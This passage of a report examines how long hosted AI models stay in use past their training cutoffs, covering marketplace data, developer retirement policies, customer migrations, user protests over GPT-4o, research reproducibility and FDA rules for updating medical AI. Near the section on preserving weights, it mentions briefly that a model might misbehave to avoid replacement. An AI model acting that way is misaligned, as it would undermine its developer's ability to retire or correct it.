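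Weekly use of each model was reconstructed mainly from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's pages and combined with list prices. The data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version's weekly revenue is the amount of text customers sent to it times the input price, plus the amount they received from it times the output price. Its revenue share is that revenue divided by the total for all paid versions that week.

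Zhang and colleagues concentrated on 62 leading versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they appeared. They started the count at week four, to leave out the period when customers were first trying a version. The median version lost half its revenue share in the next twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and about 96% in a year. They also ran a regression that compares each version only with itself at other ages. In simplified form it is

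$$\ln s_i(a) = \alpha_i - \delta a + \varepsilon_i(a)$$

where $s_i(a)$ is the revenue share of version $i$ at an age of $a$ weeks, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for that version, $\delta$ is the weekly decay and $\varepsilon_i(a)$ is the remaining error. They estimated $\delta$ at 0.070, which means that a version loses about 7% of its remaining share every week and half of it in ten.

Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues looked inside 277 applications and found that existing applications were replacing their models. A leading version's share of each application's use fell by 0.056 a week, almost as fast as on the marketplace as a whole. If the pattern had come only from new applications crowding out old ones that never changed their model, the old applications' users would not have benefited.

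Developers keep serving model versions long after most customers have moved on. A version typically has about 1% of its peak share by the time it shuts down. The median service life was 16 months across 141 dated snapshots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and Microsoft's cloud normally retires a version 18 months after launch.

### The average age of hosted use

These figures give a rough average age for the models behind OpenRouter's revenue. If developers release comparable versions at a steady rate and each loses share at the rate $\delta$, the revenue from versions of age $a$ is proportional to $e^{-\delta a}$. The average age since release, weighted by revenue, is then

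$$\bar{a} = \frac{\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-\delta a}\,da}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta a}\,da} = \frac{1}{\delta} = \frac{1}{0.070} \approx 14 \text{ weeks}$$

With nine months between cutoff and release, the average model in use is about a year past its cutoff. A norm that gains one point a year has moved about one point in that time. The average gap stays the same as long as releases and switching continue at the same pace, so hosted models in this marketplace don't become more outdated overall, though they can for a particular customer who doesn't switch models. About three quarters of the average gap comes from the months before release, which no upgrade setting can shorten.

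The 14-week average is probably an underestimate, because the formula leaves out the slow start in a version's first weeks and uses only the decay of leading versions. Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of different ages in the same week and found a decay of 0.057 for leading versions and as little as 0.038 for all versions, which would put the average at 18 to 26 weeks.

A larger reservation is that programming accounts for half of the text that OpenRouter classifies by use, and an outdated social norm rarely matters there. Decline was slower in several uses where norms matter more, and for translation Zhang and colleagues found none at all. With no decline, $1/\delta$ is infinite, so the calculation needs a retirement date. If every version disappears at age $L$, the average becomes

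$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{\delta} - \frac{L}{e^{\delta L}-1}$$

which approaches $L/2$ as $\delta$ approaches zero. The last column of the table applies this formula with $L$ set to 16 months. The decay rates by use refer to shares of text, not of revenue.

| Use | Weekly decay | Time to lose half its share | Average age since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.081 | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Legal | 0.031 | 22 weeks | 23 weeks |
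| Role-play | 0.024 | 29 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Health | 0.018 | 38 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Translation | 0.000 | No decline | 35 weeks |

Zhang and colleagues caution that in translation, role-play and health, customers are still adopting a version for much of its first year, and this hides some of the later decline. Even if the figures are taken at face value, the average translation model would be about 17 months past its cutoff. It would therefore be less than one and a half points behind on a norm that gains a point a year.

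Customers seem to switch models mainly to get more capable ones, and they get newer norms as a side effect. Demirer and colleagues found that role-play and translation relied mostly on models well below the best available, so a stronger release gives customers who use models for these tasks less reason to switch. But translation often involves choices that depend on norms, such as whether to write "he" or "she" for a doctor when the original language doesn't specify. Norms may therefore be updated most slowly in uses where they matter more than capability.

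A version's share can also fall while people keep using it. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year. Among leading versions still on sale at the end of that year, median revenue was only 8% lower than in week four. An old version can therefore produce nearly as much text as before, while the average age of models in use stays low because so much new use goes to newer ones. The average is also weighted by revenue, so it mostly reflects the biggest customers, such as coding tools. A small charity's assistant hardly affects it, even if many tenants depend on that assistant.

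### The businesses missing from the marketplace

People use OpenRouter because they want to be able to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts usually buy directly from a developer or cloud provider, so OpenRouter's figures don't include their use. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to migrate more slowly because they have to check a new version against systems they have already validated. Zhang and colleagues add that customers with little traffic may never save enough to cover the cost of switching, but they don't estimate how much slower either group is. OpenRouter's figures also exclude developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, where the developer can change the model for everyone at once.

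Demirer and colleagues had data on individual firms that used Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025, a group that probably includes more established companies. In any given month, at least about half of the firms used a single model, and most of the others relied on one model for more than 90% of their use. The norms in a company's AI output may thus depend almost entirely on one model, so it matters how long the company keeps that model. The paper's six main findings do not include how long firms kept a model, but this could presumably be calculated from the underlying daily records of each firm's use of each model.

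Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analyzed AI use by more than a thousand customers of the company, which sells monitoring software. GPT-4o was still the most common model in their requests in March 2026, although its revenue share on the OpenRouter marketplace had dropped below 1% within a year of its May 2024 launch, according to Zhang and colleagues. By March 2026, GPT-4o was 29 months past its October 2023 cutoff, more than twice the marketplace average. A norm changing as fast as British opinion on birth certificates would have shifted by about 18 points in those 29 months.

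The two sources are not fully comparable because Datadog counted requests and organisations, while the OpenRouter figure is a share of revenue. GPT-4o covers several snapshots, so some customers may have moved from one snapshot to another. Datadog's customers are also more technically minded than most companies. But 22% of the organisations Datadog examined were still using GPT-4o, and it found that they tried new models quickly but were slow to drop old ones.

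a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that, in a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 46% of OpenAI's enterprise customers had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro in production. Many still used earlier models, often because they had adopted them early and found that they "work well enough". The survey covered 100 executives at large companies, and the firm is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. A model can keep working well enough by this standard while its norms become outdated, because people have no reason to check its norms when its output is in the right format.

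No published data appear to show directly how long large companies keep a model version. Companies that pin a hosted model can normally use it only until its developer withdraws it. A few customers may be able to keep using it after that by paying for dedicated capacity, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

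## What happens when a developer retires a hosted model

Developers withdraw a hosted model in two steps. Deprecation is the announcement that the developer will withdraw a model, usually with a date and a suggested replacement. Retirement, or shutdown, is the day the model stops answering requests. Retirement removes the model's outdated norms from that service, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the replacement's norms.

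### From notice to shutdown

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on January 14, 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The company emails customers who use a deprecated model and lists the shutdown date in its documentation. The snapshot works as usual until January 14, after which the standard API will reject requests for it.

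OpenAI gave three months' notice in this case. It promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants such as coding models, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. It gave no reason for the shorter notice in this case.

Other companies have different terms. The table gives the main ones, from documentation dated between May and November 2026.

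| Service | Minimum notice | Earliest retirement | Fine-tuned versions | After the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, three months or about two weeks, by type of model | No general minimum | Retire with the base model | Requests fail, but some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | A "not sooner than" date for each active model | No separate terms | Requests fail |
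| Google Cloud | No fixed period | Google sets a date once the next stable version is out | New tuning stops a month before | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Normally 18 months after launch | Often retire later than the base model | Standard deployments switch to a newer model unless the customer has opted out |

Most of these terms protect customers from losing a model too soon, but few limit how long it can stay available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 retired on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after its snapshot date, while Claude Haiku 3 lasted more than 25 months. A "not sooner than" date would have allowed either lifespan because it sets no maximum. Amazon and Google also sell Claude models and can set their own retirement dates, so the same model may stay available longer from one seller than another. Microsoft comes closest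 to setting a maximum age, since it sets a retirement date at launch and refuses all requests for an extension.

Google's dates have been less firm. In March 2026, Google typically set a retirement date when it released a model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was due to be retired on June 17. By May, Google was waiting for the next stable version before announcing a date, and had postponed the model's retirement to October 16 at the earliest. It later set the date at October 20 for Google Cloud, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*. The model stayed available for longer through the Gemini API, which Google sells as a separate service.

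Some retirements on the Gemini API produce no error. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been generally available for eight weeks. Software that requested the older model by its exact name kept working, but the newer model now produced the replies. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of Google's announcements, lists a similar redirect for Gemini 2.5 Flash from December 1, with 29 days' notice. In September, Google had told existing users that the 2.5 models were not deprecated.

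Customers with fine-tuned models face the hardest change. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with their base model and is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Existing customers can't start new training there on or after January 6, 2027, eight days before OpenAI retires the GPT-4o snapshot. A housing association that had fine-tuned GPT-4o on several hundred approved letters would have to fine-tune another model before January 6, describe its preferred style in written instructions, or switch to another provider.

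Some customers can't move to the recommended model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a family wellness app explained that the app's data had to stay in Canada, where none of the suggested replacements seemed to run. The post also mentions a notice from Google that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026. Some customers may therefore keep using a model after its published retirement date.

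### The reasons developers give

Developers retire models mainly to free computers for newer ones. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Ten models cost about ten times as much to keep ready as one, even if hardly anyone uses nine of them. Google also gave capacity as its reason for closing the Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft say more generally that better models have arrived.

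None of the four companies gives outdated social norms as a reason for retiring a model. OpenAI comes closest by saying that its newer models are "safer", because safety training includes judgments about how an assistant should treat people. A safer model may well have newer norms on some subjects, such as how to respond to someone in distress. But whether an application letter should apologise for working from home is not really a safety question, and a model could get it wrong for years without breaching any of these policies.

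The companies also don't mention norms in their advice on choosing a replacement. OpenAI tells customers to run typical requests through both models and compare "outputs, latency, and cost". Microsoft suggests consulting benchmark rankings and testing models on the customer's own tasks. Comparing outputs could reveal a change in norms, but only to someone looking for one. Google tells customers without time to follow its migration guide to point their software to the recommended model, test the critical features and release the update.

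### How old one snapshot gets

The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will be about 29 months old when OpenAI shuts it down, and its training data is older. OpenAI's retirement notice doesn't give a training cutoff for this snapshot, but the cutoff for GPT-4o in general is October 2023. If that applies here, the snapshot will be 39 months past its cutoff on its last day. In that time, a norm that gains one point a year would have moved a little over three points, and one that moved as fast as British opinion on birth certificates did between 2019 and 2022 would have moved about 25.

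The limit also depends on where the customer bought access. Microsoft withdrew the same snapshot from standard deployments in March 2026 but plans to keep fine-tuned versions running until October 2027.

| How the customer reaches gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Last day | Age since an October 2023 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, standard deployment | March 31, 2026 | 29 months |
| OpenAI, standard API | January 14, 2027 | 39 months |
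| Microsoft, fine-tuned version | October 1, 2027 | 48 months |
| OpenAI, dedicated capacity | By agreement | No published limit |

A fine-tuned version of a model can pick up newer norms from the customer's own examples, so it can be less outdated than its age suggests on the subjects those examples cover. On other subjects, it probably keeps most of the base model's norms. Customers with the most specialised systems can therefore end up with the oldest general norms, because their systems take more work to move to a newer model.

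GPT-4o is at the older end for a hosted model. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model was 21 months past its cutoff when Google Cloud retired it and 23 months past when the Gemini API began to redirect requests. Claude Opus 3 has an August 2023 cutoff and was 29 months past it when Anthropic formally retired the model in January 2026. Anthropic still kept it available to paying subscribers, and to API customers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Someone who uses it in December 2026 is using a model 40 months past its cutoff, older than the GPT-4o snapshot will be at shutdown.

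The replacement model isn't new either. When Microsoft moved its standard customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the GPT-5.1 snapshot was already four and a half months old, and its training data was older. In April 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 and recommended Claude Haiku 4.5, a snapshot from October 2025.

### What customers do when a model goes

Kim provides the best evidence on how software projects respond to retirement. Kim compared 22,555 commits (recorded code changes) made between 2024 and 2026 in 17,703 public GitHub projects with the official retirement dates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. A commit counted as a match if its description named the retired model and contained a word such as "migrate" or "replace". Kim excluded automatic updates and changes that moved software towards the retired model. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or interfaces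 that had already shut down.

The earlier figure of 38% irrelevant changes comes from a sample of 300 matched commits that two researchers labelled independently. The irrelevant changes included edits to lists of models and commits that only mentioned a model's name. Real migrations were more common among commits made after a shutdown than before, so Kim gave the later ones more weight. This raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% in the raw data to an estimated 82%, with a confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The median commit came 39 days after the shutdown.

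The two researchers classed 40% of the real migrations after a shutdown as repairs to software in use and 45% as planned changes with no sign of a fault. Most of the rest tidied up lists of models. Some projects may also have stopped using the model earlier and corrected the code later, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that four in five applications broke. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that roughly a third of all migrations were late repairs to software in use.

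Longer notice seems to help. Among migrations away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's, which mostly had six months or more. Kim also fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - 1.36 \ln d$$

where $p$ is the probability that a migration comes after shutdown, $d$ is the length of notice in days and $\alpha$ is a constant. Tripling the notice from 60 to 180 days multiplies the odds of a late migration by $3^{-1.36}$, or about 0.22. If 89% of migrations are late at 60 days, the formula predicts 64% at 180.

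The effect is less certain than the formula suggests. Much of it comes from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a full year's notice and only 13% late migrations. The API was an interface rather than a model, and customers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. The unweighted share of late migrations ranged from 59% to 97% for OpenAI's models, which had about six to eight months' notice, and from 79% to 98% for Anthropic's. Six months' notice is probably better than two, but many projects don't use the time in either case.

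Past experience didn't seem to help projects migrate on time. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements, and 73% of their migrations were late both the first time and afterwards. The second repair came sooner, though, after a median of 22 days instead of 45.

These are public projects, many of them small, and businesses with private code and paying clients may be more careful. Programmers can also test a new model without writing about it. Still, the descriptions suggest that migration was usually routine. About 93% of migrations simply replaced the old model's name with the new one. Only 8% of descriptions mentioned a change to the prompts, and just 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or test suite. When a description named the new model, that model usually came from the same developer as the old one and was often the replacement the developer had recommended. Only about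 8% of projects switched to another company's model.

### A change of norms that nobody checks

Suppose the tenants' association pinned its housing-advice assistant to the GPT-4o snapshot and missed the emails. On January 14 the assistant stops working. A volunteer finds the error, looks up the recommended replacement, changes one line of code and asks for a test letter. The date and salutation are in the right place, so the volunteer closes the ticket. The switch has also changed everything the assistant expresses about work, family and what a landlord may ask, but no one has checked anything except the letter's layout.

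The new letters may be better. They may describe working from home as normal, where the old ones were slightly apologetic about it. But the association's standing instructions still contain the line meant to correct the old model. A new model that doesn't need this correction might apply the line too broadly and mention home working in every letter, including those of tenants who would prefer to keep it private. This example is invented, but instructions written to correct one model's faults can plausibly cause new faults in the next.

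When Microsoft upgrades a model automatically or Google redirects requests, the association doesn't even get an error message. This is better for the tenants, who don't lose their assistant for a month, but it also removes the only point at which someone at the association had to think about the model.

Nor does a newer cutoff guarantee a smaller normative gap. With $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ for the two models' positions and $n(t)$ again for the community's, the swap changes the gap by

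$$[m_{\text{new}} - n(t)] - [m_{\text{old}} - n(t)] = m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}$$

When one model replaces another, the size of the change in outputs depends only on the difference between the two models, but whether the change is an improvement depends on the community's norms. Retirement notices include neither piece of information. In the invented example of the tenant working from home, 60% of the community sees nothing odd in it, while the old model's outputs would fit a community where the share is 35%, a gap of 25 points. Suppose the new model's outputs would fit a community where the share is 85%. Its training cutoff may be two or more years later than the old model's, but the gap is still 25 points, now in the other direction.

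A retired model's recommended successor could well be no closer to current norms, since Bhatia and colleagues showed that two models' values can differ because of the training algorithm rather than the models' dates. On average, a newer model is probably still closer. But no published study appears to have compared the values of a retired model and its recommended successor with current norms, so it is unknown how often the successor is closer.

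### What people lose

Some users don't want the replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after protests. It removed the model again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X, from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026.

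About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model or for objecting to changes. Each post could count towards up to two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public value and ethics | 25% |
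| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

The sample consists of people who joined a campaign, and each account wrote about ten posts on average, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users as a whole. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, to sort the posts. But the results show that a model's manner can matter to people as much as its abilities. Users of the same product can disagree sharply about norms such as how warmly an assistant should speak and how far it should go along with someone's feelings, and for many of these users GPT-4o's manner wasn't out of date.

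Retirement also makes research harder to repeat. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its developer had deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% on one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies had been shut down. Only 14% of mentions named an exact snapshot, so other researchers may not know which version to use even when a model is still available. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4, which appears in more than 6,500 of the papers, for shutdown in October 2026, so the share of papers that relied on a shut-down model has probably risen a good deal since the count.

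Medical research has a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,242 papers whose abstracts named one of the 50 most common models. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. That figure counts GPT-4o as having no retirement date, which was correct at the time. With the January 2027 date, the share could reach about 58%. Wolfrath and colleagues used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to extract the model names from the abstracts, so their study will soon depend on a retired model too.

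After a developer retires a hosted model, researchers can still compare its saved answers with later surveys, but they can't ask it new questions. This limits the study of outdated norms in particular, because the most interesting questions may be about a norm that nobody thought was changing while the model was available.

Preserving the weights would partly solve this. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to keep the record with the weights, but the interviews aren't designed to find outdated norms. The company's reasons for these commitments include the value of old models to users and researchers, the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid replacement, and, more speculatively, the possibility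 that models have interests of their own.

Outside researchers cannot use stored weights without a way to run them. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point but gives no date. It has kept Claude Opus 3 available, but this is so far an exception, and the company does not promise the same for other models. Developers could instead let approved researchers question retired models from time to time. This would need far less capacity than a public service, since a survey of a few hundred questions takes very little computing.

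### Who chooses the new norms

Retirement also gives developers a good deal of power over norms, because the developer decides for all its users when the old norms end and which ones replace them. According to Wu, OpenAI described reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of the improvements of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. Many people would agree, but some users in the Keep4o campaign plainly didn't, and they had no say in the decision. A tenants' association that has carefully tested a model's letters might object for the same reason, since it would have to take the norms of an untested successor on trust.

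The old norms were the developer's choice too. OpenAI decided how GPT-4o should speak, just as it decided how GPT-5 should. Keeping the old model would preserve that earlier decision and impose it on people who never chose the model, such as the tenant whose letter it writes or the landlord who reads it. After a retirement, customers can still write new instructions, try another developer or download an open-weight model.

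This reply weakens the claim that keeping an old model would be neutral, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about control. A user who has worked with a model for two years has had time to learn how it behaves and work around its faults, and may reasonably prefer it to a successor with different ones. The small number of projects that changed developer in Kim's data suggests that users are also less free to leave than it sounds. The tenants have even less freedom, because they can't choose the association's model at all.

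Keeping both models available for a time would help with either concern. Microsoft normally makes a replacement available for testing about 90 days before it retires the old version, which is enough time to run a few hundred letters through both and have tenants read the ones that differ. It names the replacement no earlier than 90 to 120 days ahead, because a model chosen sooner might no longer be the best available. Developers could also publish any deliberate changes to how a new model treats people, so that customers know what to check. These steps would at least let the people affected object before the old model is retired, though they wouldn't settle which norms are right.

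### A limit that depends on cost

Hosted models rarely stay in use as long as the software in an old car, mainly because developers retire them. They do this to save the cost of running old models, without checking whether the models' norms still match what people think. A developer short of computers can therefore withdraw a model whose norms are still current and keep a more popular one whose norms may be outdated.

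The limit could therefore weaken if old models become cheap to keep. Anthropic says it is exploring public access to some retired models as it reduces the cost and complexity of providing it. That would benefit researchers, users attached to a particular model, and businesses that want to avoid another migration. But a business that never has to migrate may never replace its model, and a hosted assistant could then stay in use as long as one built into a device.

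## Regulated systems that may not change freely

A business that pins a hosted model can switch to a newer one whenever it likes, but the maker of a medical device often can't, because it may need a regulator's permission to change the model inside. These rules protect patients from untested changes, but they also make it slower and more expensive to replace an outdated norm.

### Why regulators approve a fixed version

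In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that software that kept learning in hospitals could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. The test results in the application, which come from one version, would then no longer describe the software doctors were using.

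Manufacturers of medical AI normally sell a locked algorithm, which does not change during use and gives the same result for the same input. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, describes this as still the general practice. A manufacturer can retrain a locked model at any time, but hospitals keep the old version until the manufacturer releases a new one. For many changes, the manufacturer must get the FDA's agreement before release.

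The FDA authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices between September 1995 and December 2025, 792 of them in the last three years, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. By June 2026 the agency did not appear to have authorised any that used generative AI, which writes text or makes images. These devices have fewer chances than a chatbot to express a social norm, but they can still contain one, for example in the choice of patient facts the software uses, or in clinicians' judgments about who needs treatment, which a model can learn from its training data. An assistant that writes a hospital's appointment letters probably expresses more norms, but American law does not count administrative software as a medical device, so the hospital can change it as freely as any other business could.

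### Which changes need a new submission

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the rules for later changes. The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. High-risk devices go through the more demanding premarket approval process, and any change that affects their safety or effectiveness normally needs a supplementary application. For smaller changes, the manufacturer mostly just has to keep records.

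Whether a developer must submit a change to the FDA depends on the change's effect, whatever the reason for it. Rewording an outdated phrase on a results screen would probably not require a submission, but retraining a model so that it refers different patients to a specialist probably would. The updates that matter most to patients are therefore most likely to need the FDA's review. This is reasonable because a well-meant correction can also harm patients.

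### Approving changes in advance

In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer may later make the listed changes without another submission. The FDA finalised its recommendations for these plans in December 2024 and reissued them under the same title in August 2025. The later version has the same three parts, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

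One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, in this case retraining the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms. The description also has to state whether the update will happen automatically, whether every hospital will get the same version, and roughly how often updates will come.

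The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer must fix the pass marks in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. The retrained monitor must raise significantly fewer false alarms than the original. Its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, may fall below the original's by no more than a set margin. If the retrained model fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the model.

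In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and then of all the changes together.

If the retrained monitor passes, the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling and tells users. If the new model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan covered only false alarms. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA can go to court to seek seizure of the product or a halt to its sale.

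Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already had an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for correctly clearing people without it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

### Whether an update for a changed norm would fit

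The FDA expects manufacturers to keep up with medical practice. It asks how they will add to or replace older data so that a device's performance reflects the current "standard of care", the treatment that clinicians now consider appropriate. That standard is partly a norm. The FDA also asks whether the reference standard, the answer that counts as correct for each case, will differ between the original approval and later updates. A manufacturer's update plan can include a trigger for retraining, such as drift in the data, so a manufacturer could presumably plan to relabel its cases and retrain its model whenever a medical society revises a specified guideline. None of the FDA's examples includes such a plan.

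The manufacturer would also have to foresee what kind of norm might change, because the FDA wants planned modifications to be specific and testable, and "keep the model in line with current norms" is neither. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use. Another of the FDA's examples is software that helps primary-care providers assess skin lesions. If patients came to expect such results directly, the manufacturer could not use its plan to offer them the software. Brown and Szewczyk list offering it to patients among the changes that need a new submission.

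Testing a new version against the original creates a further difficulty. Suppose (the figures are invented) that some software gives yes-or-no answers and agrees with a panel of clinicians in 92% of test cases. Clinical norms then change, and a new panel reverses the correct answer in 5% of cases. The manufacturer retrains the model, which now agrees with the new panel 92% of the time, both where the answer changed and where it didn't. Its agreement with the old answers is

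$$(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a) = 0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.878$$

where $a$ is its agreement with the new answers and $q$ is the share of answers that the new panel reversed. If the plan requires a score within two points of the original's 92% on the old answers, the update fails because it follows the new norm. On the new answers, it is the old version that scores 87.8%. The manufacturer can avoid this by planning from the start to replace the old answers, but then it has to decide in advance whose judgment will replace them.

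### How few devices have a plan

Most manufacturers haven't used this option. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. They then checked what manufacturers had reported about each plan. The table gives the results, as summarised by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

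| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

An element missing from the public record may still be in the manufacturer's confidential application. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% used a notice in the software itself. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might therefore not learn that a device now assesses patients differently.

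Dabek and colleagues consider the low take-up of 5.4% a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are as yet unidentified barriers. Manufacturers of the other 751 devices can still change them by filing a new submission, and some may have no significant changes in mind.

Use of predetermined change control plans seems to be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) found 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. Most of their planned changes involved retraining on new data, working with more equipment or improving the algorithm. The public summaries gave no thresholds at which drift would trigger retraining, so outsiders can't tell whether a change in clinical practice would lead to an update.

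In the European Union, too, an update to medical AI may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements. The paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to keep a static model on the market, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026). The reform would introduce change plans for medical devices, but again only for changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when applying for assessment.

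Safety reports are unlikely to reveal outdated norms either. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. A model whose judgments slowly become unacceptable might never be reported, since it never malfunctions.

### Race in the kidney-function equation

In 2021, American medical bodies removed race from the standard estimate of kidney function. This is a well-documented case of a changed norm in clinical software, although the software runs a short formula, not a language model.

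The glomerular filtration rate measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well. From 1999, the main American equations also took race into account. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation was

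$$\mathrm{eGFR}_{2009} = 141 \times \left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\,\text{age}} \times 1.159^{\,b}$$

where $C$ is the creatinine level and $b$ is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for anyone else. The last factor raised a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. It reflected a finding that people of African ancestry have more creatinine in their blood on average.

Many doctors came to find the use of race in kidney function equations unacceptable. The College of American Pathologists' *Eliminating Race from Equations for Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (2021) describes race as a social construct, not a biological attribute, and connects dropping it from the equations to efforts to remove structural racism from health care. A higher estimate also makes a patient's kidneys look healthier, which could delay diagnosis or treatment.

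In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question. It spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, among them accuracy and the consequences for patients' care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. It recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, which for the same man is

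$$\mathrm{eGFR}_{2021} = 142 \times \left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\,\text{age}}$$

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the 2009 equation estimates kidney function at 62.8 if he is Black and 54.2 if he isn't. The 2021 equation gives 57.5 in both cases. Doctors generally diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for three months, so a Black man with this blood result could now get a diagnosis he would not have had before.

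Deleting only the race factor would have given both men 54.2. But according to research cited in *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, an equation without the factor underestimates Black adults' kidney function more if its other coefficients stay the same than if they are adjusted. The developers therefore recalculated the whole formula, even though the norm they wanted to remove was a single visible number.

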